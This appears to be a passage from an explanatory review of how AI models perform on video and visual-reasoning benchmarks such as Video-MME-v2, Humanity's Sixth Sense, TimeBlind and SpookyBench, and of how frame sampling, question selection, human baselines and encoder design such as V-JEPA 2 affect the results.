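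Other questions require only one frame of the video. For example, the last frame answers "Who has left the kitchen by the end?", although the question seems to be about events. One way to detect this is to give the model the same frames in random order. If it does equally well, it has not used the order of events. The guidelines for Video-MME-v2 require questions about sequence and repeated actions to become hard or impossible to answer when the frames are shuffled. This rule helps annotators write better questions, but testing a model on shuffled frames is necessary to show that they succeeded. The benchmark's lowest level deliberately includes questions that a single frame can answer, such as those that involve reading a sign.

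*When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* (2026) tests models as verifiers, which accept or reject a claim about a video. It compares their accuracy on the properly ordered video with their accuracy on shuffled frames and with no video at all. When the models reasoned step by step, the Qwen and Molmo models did better with the real video than with no video on both types of example they were supposed to reject, and the differences were statistically significant. For InternVL, the improvement was significant on only one type. Its score on the other type is therefore poor evidence that it understood the video, although the video may have had an effect too small to detect.

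Memorisation is a different problem, and the risk of it grows as a benchmark ages. A model finished in summer 2025 probably did not train on a video published that October, but a model trained a year later may have. The benchmark's videos are also popular, with a median of 355,000 views, so many of them are likely to have comments, reviews or summaries online. A later model could learn the plots from those, and could also learn the questions if they appeared in its training data. If scores rise during 2026, researchers would need to test the models on new videos before attributing the whole rise to better understanding.

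### Why scores can be too low

Some models receive much less of each video than others. The Video-MME Team gave GPT-5 only 50 frames per video because of limits on the service it used, which is one frame every 12.5 seconds for a video of average length. For the same reason, the team compressed the frames for Gemini models to "60M", presumably megabytes. The human experts had the video and its sound.

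This makes both the ranking and the gap with people hard to interpret. GPT-5's group score was 5.5 points below that of Gemini 3 Flash, which received one frame a second. Extra frames helped some of the Qwen3.5 models but not others, so the difference in input could explain all or none of GPT-5's deficit.

*VidOmni-Bench* (2026), a test in which models check individual statements about a video, also gives different models different numbers of frames. Gemini 3 Flash receives one frame a second with no stated maximum, GPT 5 mini receives at most 256 frames, and Video-SALMONN 2+ 72B at most 32. For a ten-minute video, Gemini would get 600 frames and Video-SALMONN about one every nineteen seconds. The researchers followed each model's reported settings where they could, which is a reasonable way to test products as people use them. Comparing how well the models understand video would also require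 a run in which they all receive the same frames.

Choosing hard questions lowers scores as well. If a model answers 900 of a thousand ordinary questions correctly, a benchmark built from the hundred it missed would suggest that it understands almost nothing. Video-MME-v2 was less extreme, but its annotators tested draft questions on leading models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and revised them until they were hard enough to separate good answers from bad ones. Models may have a much lower error rate on ordinary questions about ordinary videos than on this benchmark.

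Selection can also distort comparisons between models, because it penalises those most like the models used to select the questions. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception whose questions were selected using models, reports 65.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 37.2% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It warns that averaging the results differently does not correct for this selection, and that rankings on its groups of questions may not hold beyond the questions it kept. If the selection favoured questions that models of GPT-5.6 Sol's generation got wrong, the gap between the two models would look larger than it is. Some groups are also very small, and in a group of ten questions, one more correct answer adds ten percentage points.

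The human baseline can make a model look worse. On Video-MME-v2, the 50 people who checked the questions also supplied the human score of 94.9%. They had not written the questions, but they had to examine the videos and wording closely and work with the annotators on corrections. If reviewers disagreed with an answer, the team could revise the question until the dispute was resolved. This improves the answer key, but it also removes many of the questions that people would otherwise get wrong. An ordinary adult who watched each ten-minute video once would probably score below 94.9%. Nobody has reported how far below, so we don't know how large the gap is between Gemini 3 Pro and a typical viewer.

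### Step-by-step reasoning and subtitles

These problems have less effect on the comparison between immediate answers and step-by-step reasoning on Video-MME-v2, because each model answers the same questions in both modes. With 64 frames, reasoning raised the group score of the 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 by 5.8 points with subtitles and 3.8 points without them. In ten of the twelve models the paper reports in both modes with 64 frames, reasoning helped more, or hurt less, with subtitles or sound than with pictures alone. Plain accuracy shows the same pattern for the larger Qwen3.5 models, so the squared score alone does not explain it.

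The Video-MME Team concludes that current models rely too heavily on language. That may be right, but subtitles also contain evidence. Someone who can read "keep an eye on that, will you?" has more to reason about than someone who sees only Ruth's mouth moving, and would benefit more from thinking it over. Tang and colleagues' results for WeMM-Video fit this simpler explanation. Reasoning added 7.4 points on Video-MME-v2 with the original sound and 5.4 without it, although they gave the model audio rather than subtitles.

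The evidence that reasoning can do harm specifically when subtitles are missing is weaker. Without subtitles, reasoning lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score by 0.6 points, which could be chance in a test with 800 groups. KimiVL-16B's drop of 3.3 points is more convincing, but it lost the same amount with subtitles. On the hardest level, its losses were 4.0 and 3.9 points. The way this model reasons seems to hurt its answers with or without subtitles.

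## Reading a scene: missed cues and unstated facts

Humanity's Sixth Sense, the benchmark on which GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% and people 93.1%, avoids some of the weaknesses of Video-MME-v2. It offers no answer options, so a model can't score well by eliminating wrong ones, and the blind control shows that the wording reveals little about the answers. Its results also help show whether models fail because they don't see what is in a picture or because they don't work out what it implies, which a total score can't show.

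Guo and colleagues, most of whom work at Scale AI or the start-up Elorian, published the test in October 2026. It has 288 still images and 234 silent video clips. Half the clips are shorter than 76 seconds, and the longest is 28 minutes. Each question has a list of facts that a correct answer must contain, usually one, and an answer missing any of them gets no credit. The team tested 25 models, normally with three attempts at each question.

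One photograph shows two teams of horses pulling ploughs across a field. The question is whether the chains between the harness and a blue plough are bearing the plough's weight. Answering requires finding the chains, seeing whether they are straight or sagging, and knowing that a load pulls a chain straight. According to the reference answer, the chains are taut and loaded. GPT-6 Astra answered that they "hang slack in drooping curves" and so carry no load. It reasoned correctly from slack chains to no load, but it was wrong that the chains were slack. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each made this mistake on all three attempts.

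Other questions leave more unstated. In another picture, several people stand around a light aircraft in a hangar, and the question is whether they are visitors or crew preparing it. The aircraft's open access panels indicate that they are crew. The same three models answered "visitors" every time. They may have failed to detect the panels, or detected them but failed to infer what they meant.

### Where models do worst

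Video was harder than still images for all but two of the 25 models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, and the average difference was 7.3 points. GPT-6 Astra scored only 4.5 points lower on video, but this understates how much harder video was for it, because the video questions are easier to guess. Without the media, it got 11.7% of the video questions right and 2.4% of the image questions. Access to the media therefore raised its score by 53 points on images and 39 on video.

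Social understanding was the weakest of the benchmark's four domains for 21 models. It covers what people intend, feel and know, as well as their roles and the unwritten rules they follow. Models averaged 24.4% on it and 34.1% on the other three domains, which cover time and cause, physical layout, and patterns and consequences. Social scores are lower partly because video questions are harder, and about three quarters of the social questions use video, compared with 37% of the rest. But if video lowers scores by 7.3 points in every domain, it explains less than three points of the roughly ten-point gap.

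A model can also rank higher overall but do much worse on one type of question. On 27 questions about what someone or something in the scene could reach, GPT-6 Astra got 22% right at its highest effort setting, while Claude Opus 5.5, nine points behind it overall, got 59%.

### Failing to see and failing to infer

Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong first attempts by their main cause. The attempts came from 24 models, all except GPT-6.1 Sol, which they added later. In 53% of cases, the model misread something visible (a perception error). In 41%, it missed or misread something the scene only implies (an inference error). In 5%, it had the facts right but drew the wrong conclusion.

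| Main cause of the error | Group | All (%) | Images (%) | Video (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misidentified an object, person or role | Perception | 19.9 | 17.7 | 22.2 |
| Misjudged size, distance or fit | Perception | 12.2 | 15.8 | 8.2 |
| Misread which way something faces | Perception | 12.0 | 18.2 | 5.1 |
| Took overlap in the picture for alignment in space | Perception | 9.1 | 14.6 | 2.9 |
| Missed the decisive cue | Inference | 21.3 | 15.2 | 28.1 |
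| Misread motion or sequence | Inference | 7.9 | 3.8 | 12.4 |
| Misread an invisible quantity from its trace | Inference | 7.4 | 6.9 | 8.0 |
| Misread intent, feeling or relationship | Inference | 4.4 | 0.3 | 8.9 |
| Three kinds of faulty conclusion | Logic | 5.3 | 7.5 | 2.9 |

Some press reports did not distinguish between perception and inference. The Russian technology site iXBT attributed 94% of the errors to machine vision, under a headline saying that AI sees the picture but doesn't understand the scene. It also described the best model's score as slightly better than random choice. Random answers to open-ended questions would almost never be right, and even educated guesses made without the pictures scored only 6.6%.

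Errors of perception and inference are harder to separate than these percentages suggest. Missing the decisive cue, the most common cause, counts as inference, but a model that missed the open panels on the aircraft may not have seen them. If missed cues counted as perception, perception would account for about three quarters of the errors and inference for a fifth. The error about the plough chains is ambiguous too. The model described straight chains as drooping, which suggests a failure of perception, but the error could count as inference because tension is invisible and has to be inferred from the chain's shape.

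The labels are uncertain because Claude Opus 5 assigned them from the question, the reference answer and the wrong answer, without the picture. This information shows that a model was wrong about the chains, but not why. A more direct method would be to ask separately whether the chains are straight or sagging. If a model answered "straight" but still answered that they carried no load, the problem would be with its inference. The benchmark doesn't pair its questions this way.

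The low figure for logic doesn't show that models reason well about scenes. If a model misreads the picture, its answer is little evidence of whether it would have reasoned correctly from the right facts. The test also excludes calculation and specialist knowledge, which leaves less room for errors of logic.

Different models tend to fail in the same way. On the 503 questions that at least five models got wrong, a median of 80% of the failing models shared the same cause. Some of this agreement may come from the labelling, since Claude Opus 5 worked from the same reference answer each time. The identical wrong answers that Elorian published also suggest that models share errors, though the company picked those examples itself and has a product to promote. According to gen-ai.news' *Elorian's first AI model wants to reason with images* (2026), Elorian launched its own model, Glimpse, about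 a week later and claimed that it beat GPT-6 Astra at reading scientific charts and captioning short videos. If the shared errors are real, taking the majority answer from several models would be a poor safeguard.

### Thinking longer and looking again

The models already reason at length, using about 4,000 tokens per question. Raising reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest improved GPT-6 Astra's score by about 11 points, Claude Opus 5.5's by 6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash's by 3. However, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on questions about past events fell from 64% to 50% at one step up in effort. Guo and colleagues cite this drop as evidence that deliberation isn't the main thing these questions require. But the model tried each of the 50 questions of this kind only once, so the drop amounts to seven questions and could be chance.

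Tools for re-examining pictures and clips made a bigger difference to some models. On 388 of the questions, four models ran inside Claude Code or Codex, programs that let a model run commands on a computer. The models could then enlarge part of a picture or extract more frames from a clip.

| Model and program | One direct answer (%) | With tools (%) | Thinking tokens per question, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
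| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 30.8 | 51.3 | 43,764 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 41.2 | 57.7 | 42,237 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 28.4 | 35.8 | 6,541 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 54.4 | 59.3 | 2,040 |

With tools, Claude Opus 5 came within about three points of GPT-6 Astra's direct answers, so many of its failures were not permanent limits of the model. Enlarging a small region gives that region more tokens, which can reveal a detail the encoder lost in the full picture. The two Claude models also used 12 to 14 times as many thinking tokens as they did without tools, so some of the gain may come from longer reasoning.

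One clip shows the end of a rugby match, and the question is which team probably won. Without tools, Claude Opus 5 chose the team in red and black because it thought a kneeling player in white looked defeated. With tools, it extracted up to eight frames a second from the moments after the whistle, zoomed in on a small group of players, and correctly concluded that the team in white had won. The reference answer cites several players in white raising their arms.

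A second look did little to reduce depth errors. Across the four models, missed cues fell from 154 to 110, but cases of mistaking overlap for alignment fell only from 102 to 101. In one picture, a lightbulb appears directly above a bald man, and the question is where it would land if it fell. Claude Opus 5's direct answer, that it would land behind him, was correct. With tools, the model measured the bulb's position, drew a vertical line down the picture and concluded that the bulb would hit his head. The measurement was precise but irrelevant, because the light on his head and the lack of a shadow under his chin showed that the bulb hung behind him.

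Guo and colleagues say that zooming cannot recover lost depth. But people answered from the same flat pictures, so the lighting and the relative sizes of things often still gave clues to depth, which the models failed to use.

More inspection doesn't guarantee better answers on specialist material either. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gives models tools for inspecting scientific images and counts a task only if a model gets it right in all three attempts. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol 59%, although Claude made 3.6 times as many tool calls.

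### How fair the comparison with people is

Requiring all reviewers to agree raises the human score, because the questions that survive are mostly ones that people find easy. If three reviewers answer independently, a question has a 34% chance of surviving when 70% of people would give the author's answer, and an 86% chance when 95% would. However, the published procedure has no step that removes questions because models got them right, so the low model scores are more informative than those on a test built from the models' own failures.

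The human baseline has one answer per question, and 486 of the 522 answers (93.1%) were correct. The twenty annotators were unsure about 63 of their answers but still got 85.7% of those right. Professional image annotators probably pay closer attention than casual viewers, so an ordinary adult might score lower. Even if ordinary adults scored 80%, GPT-6 Astra would be more than 25 points behind.

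Some questions are open to criticism. One asks whether actors in white costumes are touching any of the other actors. A close-up should settle this, so the question seems to test eyesight, despite the rule against such tests. Another shows a heap of debris and asks what caused it. GPT-6 Astra answered that it was an earthquake, but the correct answer is that the picture doesn't show the cause. Few other questions test whether a model recognises insufficient evidence. Guo and colleagues treat scores on questions about beliefs and intentions as agreement with the annotators, and do not claim to know what the people in the clips were thinking.

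Claude Opus 5 also graded the answers, comparing them with the human reference answers without seeing the pictures. To check its grading, the team had models from OpenAI and Google regrade five models' answers. The three judges agreed on more than 95% of answers and ranked the five models in the same order, and Claude Opus 5 didn't appear to favour itself. The strictest judge gave scores about 2.4 points lower on average. A difference of that size could change the order of two closely matched models, but could not account for a 40-point gap between models and people. But all three judges had to treat the reference answer as true, so none could correct a human mistake in it.

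### Tests of what is visible

BabyVision, a benchmark from January 2026, focuses on visual perception. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*, its 388 tasks include finding the odd one out among 49 similar patterns, following tangled lines and counting stacked blocks. The best model at the time, Gemini 3 Pro, got 49.7% right, while adults got 94.1%. On a shorter version, it beat the average three-year-old but was about 20 points behind the average six-year-old. It scored 20.5% on counting blocks, where people scored 100%. Google and its competitors have released several generations of models since then, so these results are historical.

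BabyVision attributes models' errors to a "verbalization bottleneck", in which a model translates the picture into language before reasoning about it and loses whatever words can't express, such as the exact curve of an outline. Picture tokens aren't words, so the input itself isn't translated into language. The loss may happen during reasoning, which models write out largely in words, or earlier, in the encoder. BabyVision also tested image generators, which could draw their solutions, but that ability was evidently not enough. The best generator scored 18.3% on a separate set of drawing tasks, and all of them failed completely on the mazes.

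Newer models do much better on simple pictures. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, some with images. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The team grouped the prompts into families of four close variants. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four variants correctly on four attempts each, or 16 times in total. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right, but averaged 85.8% on families. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% on single answers and 92.4% on families, according to a press report by Faisal (2026), *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

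GPT-6.2 Astra's errors clustered in a small number of families. If each answer had an independent 2.2% chance of being wrong, the model would complete 0.978¹⁶, or about 70%, of the families, but it completed 92.4%. It seems to answer most kinds of question correctly every time and to get a few wrong repeatedly. The three models that misjudged the plough chains on every attempt were similarly consistent.

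Four human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models' scores. But the raters didn't have to give 16 correct answers to earn credit, so there is no human score to compare with the 92.4%.

The selection of questions put the models at a disadvantage, because each original prompt had to be one that at least one of five models from spring 2026 got wrong at least once in four tries. One of the five was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model. The newest models get nearly all of the prompts right on a single attempt. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes their progress over six months as significant. Google tested its own models alongside its competitors', but OpenAI's models took the top two places, so the ranking does not look like self-promotion.

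Perception was still the main weakness, accounting for 73% of the wrong answers. Faisal reports that misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31% of all errors, and miscounting another 23%. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped far less with visual tasks than with text and symbols.

Models may do well on this exam and poorly on Humanity's Sixth Sense partly because the questions differ in how much they direct attention. The neon-sign question specifies exactly where to look, while many of the sixth-sense questions require the model to find the relevant detail itself. In the kitchen clip, a model might always answer "Is there haze at the left edge?" correctly, yet overlook the haze when asked why Ruth is annoyed. This explanation fits the large share of missed cues, but nobody has tested it by asking the same model both kinds of question about the same pictures.

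### Successive models

Scores on Humanity's Sixth Sense vary widely between successive models from the same company. The table lists each series from older to newer. Most scores have a margin of error of three to four points.

| Series | Scores (%) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Sol | GPT-5.6: 30.0; GPT-6: 31.2; GPT-6.1: 46.6 |
| OpenAI, Luna | GPT-5.6: 21.6; GPT-6: 21.0 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus | 4.8: 23.5; 5: 30.5; 5.5: 44.6 |
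| Anthropic, Claude Fable | 5: 34.5; 5.1: 40.8 |
| Google, Gemini Flash | 3.5: 32.6; 3.6: 31.9; 3.7: 39.8; 3.8: 41.6 |
| Meta, Muse Spark | 1.2: 24.5; 1.3: 37.4 |

GPT-6 Sol did not clearly improve on GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-6.1 Sol then gained 15.4 points. Claude Opus 5.5 gained 14.1 points over Claude Opus 5. Longer reasoning can't explain either gain, because both models used fewer thinking tokens per question than their predecessors. GPT-6.1 Sol used about 2,300, down from 3,300, and Claude Opus 5.5 used about 1,500, down from 2,900.

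Claude Opus 5.5 gained 18.8 points on still images and 8.6 on video, while GPT-6.1 Sol gained 13.7 on images and 17.4 on video. Social understanding remained the weakest domain for both models, at about 35%.

Gemini 4 Argon, which the paper does not cover, led Scale Labs' ranking with 55.4%, but its lead over GPT-6 Astra was within the margin of error. GPT-6.2 Astra, the leader on Humanity's First Exam, has no score in the paper and is not in the ranking's top three.

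## Following motion, order and cause

About one in eight of the video errors that Guo and colleagues sorted came from misreading motion or the order of events. But their test did not isolate the ability to follow events over time, and a single frame is often enough to work out what happened. Other researchers have built clips in which no single frame gives the answer, which test more directly whether a model can follow change.

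### How a model knows when a frame occurred

Without position information, a model would receive a video's tokens as an unordered set. A position code supplies this information by altering the numbers in each token according to where in the video it comes from. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes such a code for a video encoder built at Meta. The software cuts a video into blocks 16 pixels wide, 16 high and two frames deep, and makes one token from each. It divides each token's numbers into three roughly equal parts, for time, height and width. When the model compares two tokens, it groups the numbers in each part into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. For tokens at times t and s, it rotates a given pair in the time part by tθ and sθ, so the result of the comparison depends on t − s. The comparison can therefore reflect how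 far apart two moments are and which came first.

The other remedy is to write the time as text, as WeMM-Video does. A position code of this kind counts steps, and a step can span a fraction of a second or ten seconds, depending on the sampling rate. A written timestamp gives the time itself, which a model needs to answer a question like "When does the alarm go off?"

A model can identify exactly when each frame occurred and still not follow the motion. *Lost in Motion* (2026) tested models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, on videos of gauges with a running digital clock in the picture. The movements were simple, with at most one change of direction. The models read the clock almost perfectly but could not reliably read the moving gauges.

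### What separate frames leave out

Near the end of the kitchen clip, Owen pockets his phone. A frame that shows the phone halfway in his pocket would look the same if he were taking it out, so even an accurate description of that frame would fit both actions. Telling them apart requires another frame and the order of the two. Judging speed also requires knowing the time between frames. The difference between Ruth laying the knife down and slamming it may show only in the last tenth of a second. Repeated motion can disappear altogether. If someone shakes a cup exactly twice a second, the cup will be in the same place in every frame of a video sampled once a second.

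Models struggle to identify direction even when the whole picture moves. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) asked eight models which of six ways a camera was moving. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 24.3% right and the worst, GPT-5-nano, got 13.7%, compared with 98% for people and 16.7% for guessing. The models also tended to say that a vehicle was staying in its lane when it was changing lanes. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and some are small, so the scores don't show how current models would do.

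### Paired clips

*TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 600 pairs of clips averaging 8.5 seconds. The two clips in a pair show the same people, objects and background, and differ only in what happens over time. For example, a girl walking in a park gradually speeds up in one clip and slows down in the other. Each pair has two questions, such as "Does the girl gradually speed up?" and "Does the girl gradually slow down?", and the correct answer to each differs between the clips. The model receives one clip and one question at a time, and gets credit for the pair only if all four answers are right.

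Each of the four answers in a pair has two options, so random guessing earns credit for (1/2)⁴, or 6.25%, of the pairs. A model that ignores order but answers consistently gives the same answer to a question for both clips, and one of those answers must be wrong. It therefore gets half of the single answers right but earns credit for none of the pairs.

Li and colleagues checked this by giving GPT-5 the frames in random order. It got 49.6% of single answers and 3.0% of pairs right. With the frames in the correct order, one per second, it got 77.3% of answers and 46.3% of pairs right. Gemini 3 Pro did about as well, with 76.2% and 48.2%. The human baseline was 99.3% and 98.2%. The four human raters also saw one clip and one question at a time, and the four parts of each pair went to different people, so nobody could compare the clips.

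Shortcuts are unlikely to explain why the models score so much higher on single answers than on pairs, although Li and colleagues suggest that they do. In their design, a shortcut that ignores time gets only half of the single answers right, so Gemini 3 Pro must have used the order of events on many questions to score 76%. If its errors had been independent, it would have gotten all four answers right for 34% of the pairs (0.762⁴). It did so for 48%, so it seems able to tell some pairs apart but not others.

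Results depended heavily on what changed between the clips. GPT-5 completed 58.3% of the pairs about what happened, such as a door opening or closing, but only 32.4% of those about how it happened, including speed, force, direction and number of repetitions. Gemini 3 Pro completed only 24.3% of the pairs about direction.

The table shows newer scores for silent video, which Tang and colleagues published in November 2026. Higher is better, but the tests have different scales and guessing rates, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

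| Test | Gemini 3 Flash | Seed2.0-Mini | Qwen3.6-35B | WeMM-Video-35B, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TempCompass | 88.1 | 85.9 | 83.7 | 84.3 |
| TimeBlind | 77.9 | 80.6 | 77.0 | 78.0 |
| MotionBench | 65.0 | 68.4 | 66.1 | 65.7 |
| TOMATO | 45.9 | 53.8 | 51.4 | 52.5 |

The TimeBlind scores are almost certainly percentages of single answers, although Tang and colleagues do not name the measure. If they were percentages of pairs, even MiniCPM-o, a 9-billion-parameter model, would be far above Gemini 3 Pro, with 60.5 against 48.2. As percentages of single answers, the scores put several fairly small models level with the best models of early 2026. These models still get about one answer in five wrong, while people get fewer than one in a hundred wrong. In one of Li and colleagues' runs, GPT-5 got 79.5% of single answers and 50.8% of pairs right, so the best score in the table probably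 corresponds to getting about half of the pairs right.

Scores have been harder to raise on TOMATO, a 2024 benchmark of about 1,400 questions, than on TempCompass. According to Li and colleagues, the best model when TOMATO was released scored 57.3 points below people. In 2025 the highest score among models with about 8 billion parameters was 40.3, by a model with V-JEPA 2 as its encoder. WeMM-Video-9B now scores 48.5.

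Gemini 3 Flash scores 55.6 on Video-MME-v2 without sound, compared with 44.4 for ByteDance's Seed2.0-Mini, but it scores lower than Seed2.0-Mini on TOMATO, TimeBlind and MotionBench. The ability to follow motion seems partly separate from general skill with video, though different sampling rates could also explain this pattern. The table does not include GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon, which may do better.

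### Shapes that only motion reveals

People can often spot a camouflaged moth the moment it moves. Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Time Blindness*, used this effect to remove all useful information from individual frames. Their benchmark, SpookyBench, has 451 videos of black and white dots. In most of them, the dots inside a hidden word or shape drift one way while those outside drift the other way. If N₁ and N₂ are two fixed patterns of random dots, and v is the speed, the picture at time t is

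N₁(x, y + vt) inside the shape and N₂(x, y − vt) outside it.

One test uses videos in which each frame is noise on its own, and the hidden words, objects and scenes are visible only while the video plays. Six people identified about 98% of them. Every model scored zero, including the newest tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B.

Some of those zeros may be a poor measure of the models' abilities. When Upadhyay and colleagues showed the videos to three people at lower frame rates, accuracy fell from 95.6% at 30 frames a second to 59.4% at ten, 12.8% at five and zero at one. If Gemini 2.5 Pro received the videos at Google's default rate of one frame a second, no viewer could have done better. But GPT-4o and three small Qwen models still scored zero when the team tested them at rates up to 30 frames a second.

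Software can extract this kind of motion. *GenMatter* (2026), a method for grouping the parts of a scene that move together, picked out objects in 140 videos where motion was the main cue. It beat one specialised method on 111 of them and another on 133. It relies mostly on optical flow, a calculation of how far each part of the picture moves from one frame to the next.

### Cause and physical expectation

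A viewer needs to know the order of events, and have some idea of what smoke alarms do, to say that smoke set off an alarm. The causal questions in TimeBlind mostly test the order. In one pair of clips, someone presses a switch twice, and the light goes out at the first press in one clip and at the second in the other. GPT-5 completed 50.0% of the causal pairs, Gemini 3 Pro 37.5% and the openly released Qwen3-VL-235B 7.5%. The scores are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 pairs, so GPT-5's lead over Gemini may be due to chance. It is harder to explain by chance why both scored higher than the Qwen model.

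Researchers test physical expectations in AI models with a method from the study of infants. If a toy rolls behind a screen and the screen then falls to reveal nothing, a baby tends to look for longer than if the toy were there. Psychologists take the longer look as a sign that the event violated an expectation. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) describes the equivalent for a model, a surprise score for each frame. If the model predicts what comes next, the score can be the distance between its prediction and what appears. A model whose predictions follow the physical world should have a higher surprise score for an impossible clip than for a possible one. Guessing would pick out the impossible clip half the time.

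*IntPhys 2* (2025) uses computer-generated scenes to apply this method to four principles: objects continue to exist when hidden, don't change into something else, move along unbroken paths, and don't pass through one another. Each pair of clips differs by a single violation, according to *LikePhys* (2025), so an odd texture or an unusual camera angle should affect both clips equally. The benchmark also includes moving shadows, natural obstructions and some moving cameras. Most models scored around 50%, no better than guessing, while people were almost perfect. These results are from mid-2025, so they don't show how late-2026 models would do.

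The method also doesn't suit video generators that work from a text prompt. *LikePhys* notes that they can't take in the first half of a clip and predict the rest, which this kind of surprise score requires.

The original *IntPhys* (2018) found that systems that predicted the outlines of objects did better than earlier ones that predicted every pixel. It concluded that prediction at a more abstract level was worth pursuing.

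### Learning by predicting what is missing

V-JEPA 2 takes that approach much further. During training, the software removes blocks from a video. An encoder turns what remains into lists of numbers, and a second network, the predictor, estimates the numbers for the missing blocks. It doesn't try to reproduce their pixels. Assran and colleagues train both networks to minimise

|P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)|,

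where x is the video with blocks removed, y is the complete video, E is the encoder, P is the predictor and Δ marks the missing places. Ē is a copy of the encoder that changes more slowly, as a running average of earlier versions. It supplies the target numbers. This arrangement prevents an easy way of cheating, in which the encoder gives every video the same numbers and all the predictions come out right.

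Predicting numbers instead of pixels lets the model ignore unpredictable details. In the kitchen, it could ignore the folds in the cloth and still learn that a hand moving towards a pocket will probably reach it. Training requires no captions, so the team could use more than a million hours of ordinary video.

The largest gains were on tests that require several frames. With a small classifier trained on its output, V-JEPA 2 identified 77.3% of the actions in Something-Something v2, a collection of short clips of people handling objects. The best encoder designed for still images identified 55.4%. On ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs, V-JEPA 2 was slightly behind the best image encoders. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024) reported the same strength in fine-grained motion for the team's previous model. Part of the advantage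 may come from the training videos, which included unlabelled clips from Something-Something v2. The team says it kept the test clips out of the collection it filtered.

V-JEPA 2 was also better than earlier systems at predicting what someone in a kitchen would do one second later. Its five best guesses included the right action 39.7% of the time, averaged over types of action, compared with 27.6% for the previous best system. Its accuracy fell when it predicted further ahead. After additional training on less than 62 hours of robot video, a version of the model could plan a robot arm's movements in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data. It picked up and placed a cup in 80% of attempts and a box in 65%. However, the researchers had to try several camera positions by hand to find one that worked well. They also gave the robot pictures of the intermediate steps, because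 errors build up over longer plans.

V-JEPA 2 also failed on motion-only video. Upadhyay and colleagues trained it to detect whether a noise video contained a moving shape, and it did no better than chance, even on the training videos. They attribute this to architectures that process frames individually, but V-JEPA 2 makes each token from two frames and compares tokens across time. A more likely reason, though untested, is that its training teaches it to ignore unpredictable detail such as random dots.

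Researchers are still developing the approach. V-JEPA 2.1, from a partly overlapping team, is meant to produce more detailed features, and *LeVJEPA* (2026) is meant to make training more efficient. *MotionJEPA* (2026) addresses "temporal feature collapse", presumably a tendency for the encoder's output to stay nearly the same as a scene changes. If so, the training can still produce an encoder that represents a scene well but its motion poorly.

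### Too few frames, weak encoders or uninformative captions

Models may fail at motion because they get too few frames, because their encoders represent change poorly, or because the captions they learn from rarely describe it. TimeBlind tests the first explanation directly by varying the sampling rate. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each model completed at each of three rates.

| Model | 1 frame a second | 5 frames a second | 10 frames a second |
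|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48.2 | 56.2 | 49.7 |
| GPT-5 | 46.3 | 51.0 | 49.3 |
| Molmo2-8B | 31.2 | 31.7 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 25.8 | 35.0 | 26.5 |

Three of the models did better at five frames a second, but Gemini 3 Pro was still 42 points behind people. Most of the gains disappeared at ten frames a second, so these models have trouble using extra frames even in clips of a few seconds. Li and colleagues list the same human score at every rate, probably because people watched only the full video. The 50-point gap at one frame a second is therefore a slightly unfair comparison, since some pairs may be impossible to tell apart at that rate.

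An experiment with SpookyBench distinguishes between two possible causes of failure: seeing too few frames and being unable to extract motion. Upadhyay and colleagues calculated the optical flow with a standard method and drew the edges of the moving regions onto the noisy frames. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from zero to 59.1%, and Qwen2-VL-7B's from zero to 51.5%. The models could recognise the hidden words and objects once other software had turned motion into lines. But both models scored under 4% on moving scenes, because the outlines came out broken and hard to read.

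The team also trained two open models on 400 of the videos, and both still scored zero on the test. This suggests that unfamiliarity with the material is not the whole problem, but 400 videos is very little, and the result doesn't rule out that training on millions of captions that describe motion would help. Noise videos are also an extreme case, and a model that can't find a word in moving dots may still be able to follow a hand across a kitchen.

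For ordinary video, the most useful comparison comes from Assran and colleagues. They attached four encoders to the same language model and trained each combination on the same 18 million examples, without updating the encoders. Only the encoder and its input resolution differed between combinations. The table compares V-JEPA 2 with Perception Encoder, the strongest of the three image encoders.

| Test | Perception Encoder | V-JEPA 2 |
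|---|---|---|
| TemporalBench | 27.5 | 33.3 |
| MVP (paired clips) | 26.7 | 31.1 |
| TVBench | 51.6 | 55.9 |
| TOMATO | 34.0 | 37.0 |
| PerceptionTest | 72.3 | 72.0 |

V-JEPA 2 led by three to six points on the tests focused on time and motion, and was level on PerceptionTest, which is broader. The encoder therefore matters. Every combination learned from the same captions, so captions can't explain the difference. But the improvement is small compared with the gap to human performance. WeMM-Video-9B, which uses a different encoder, has since scored 48.5 on TOMATO, well above V-JEPA 2's best result on that test.

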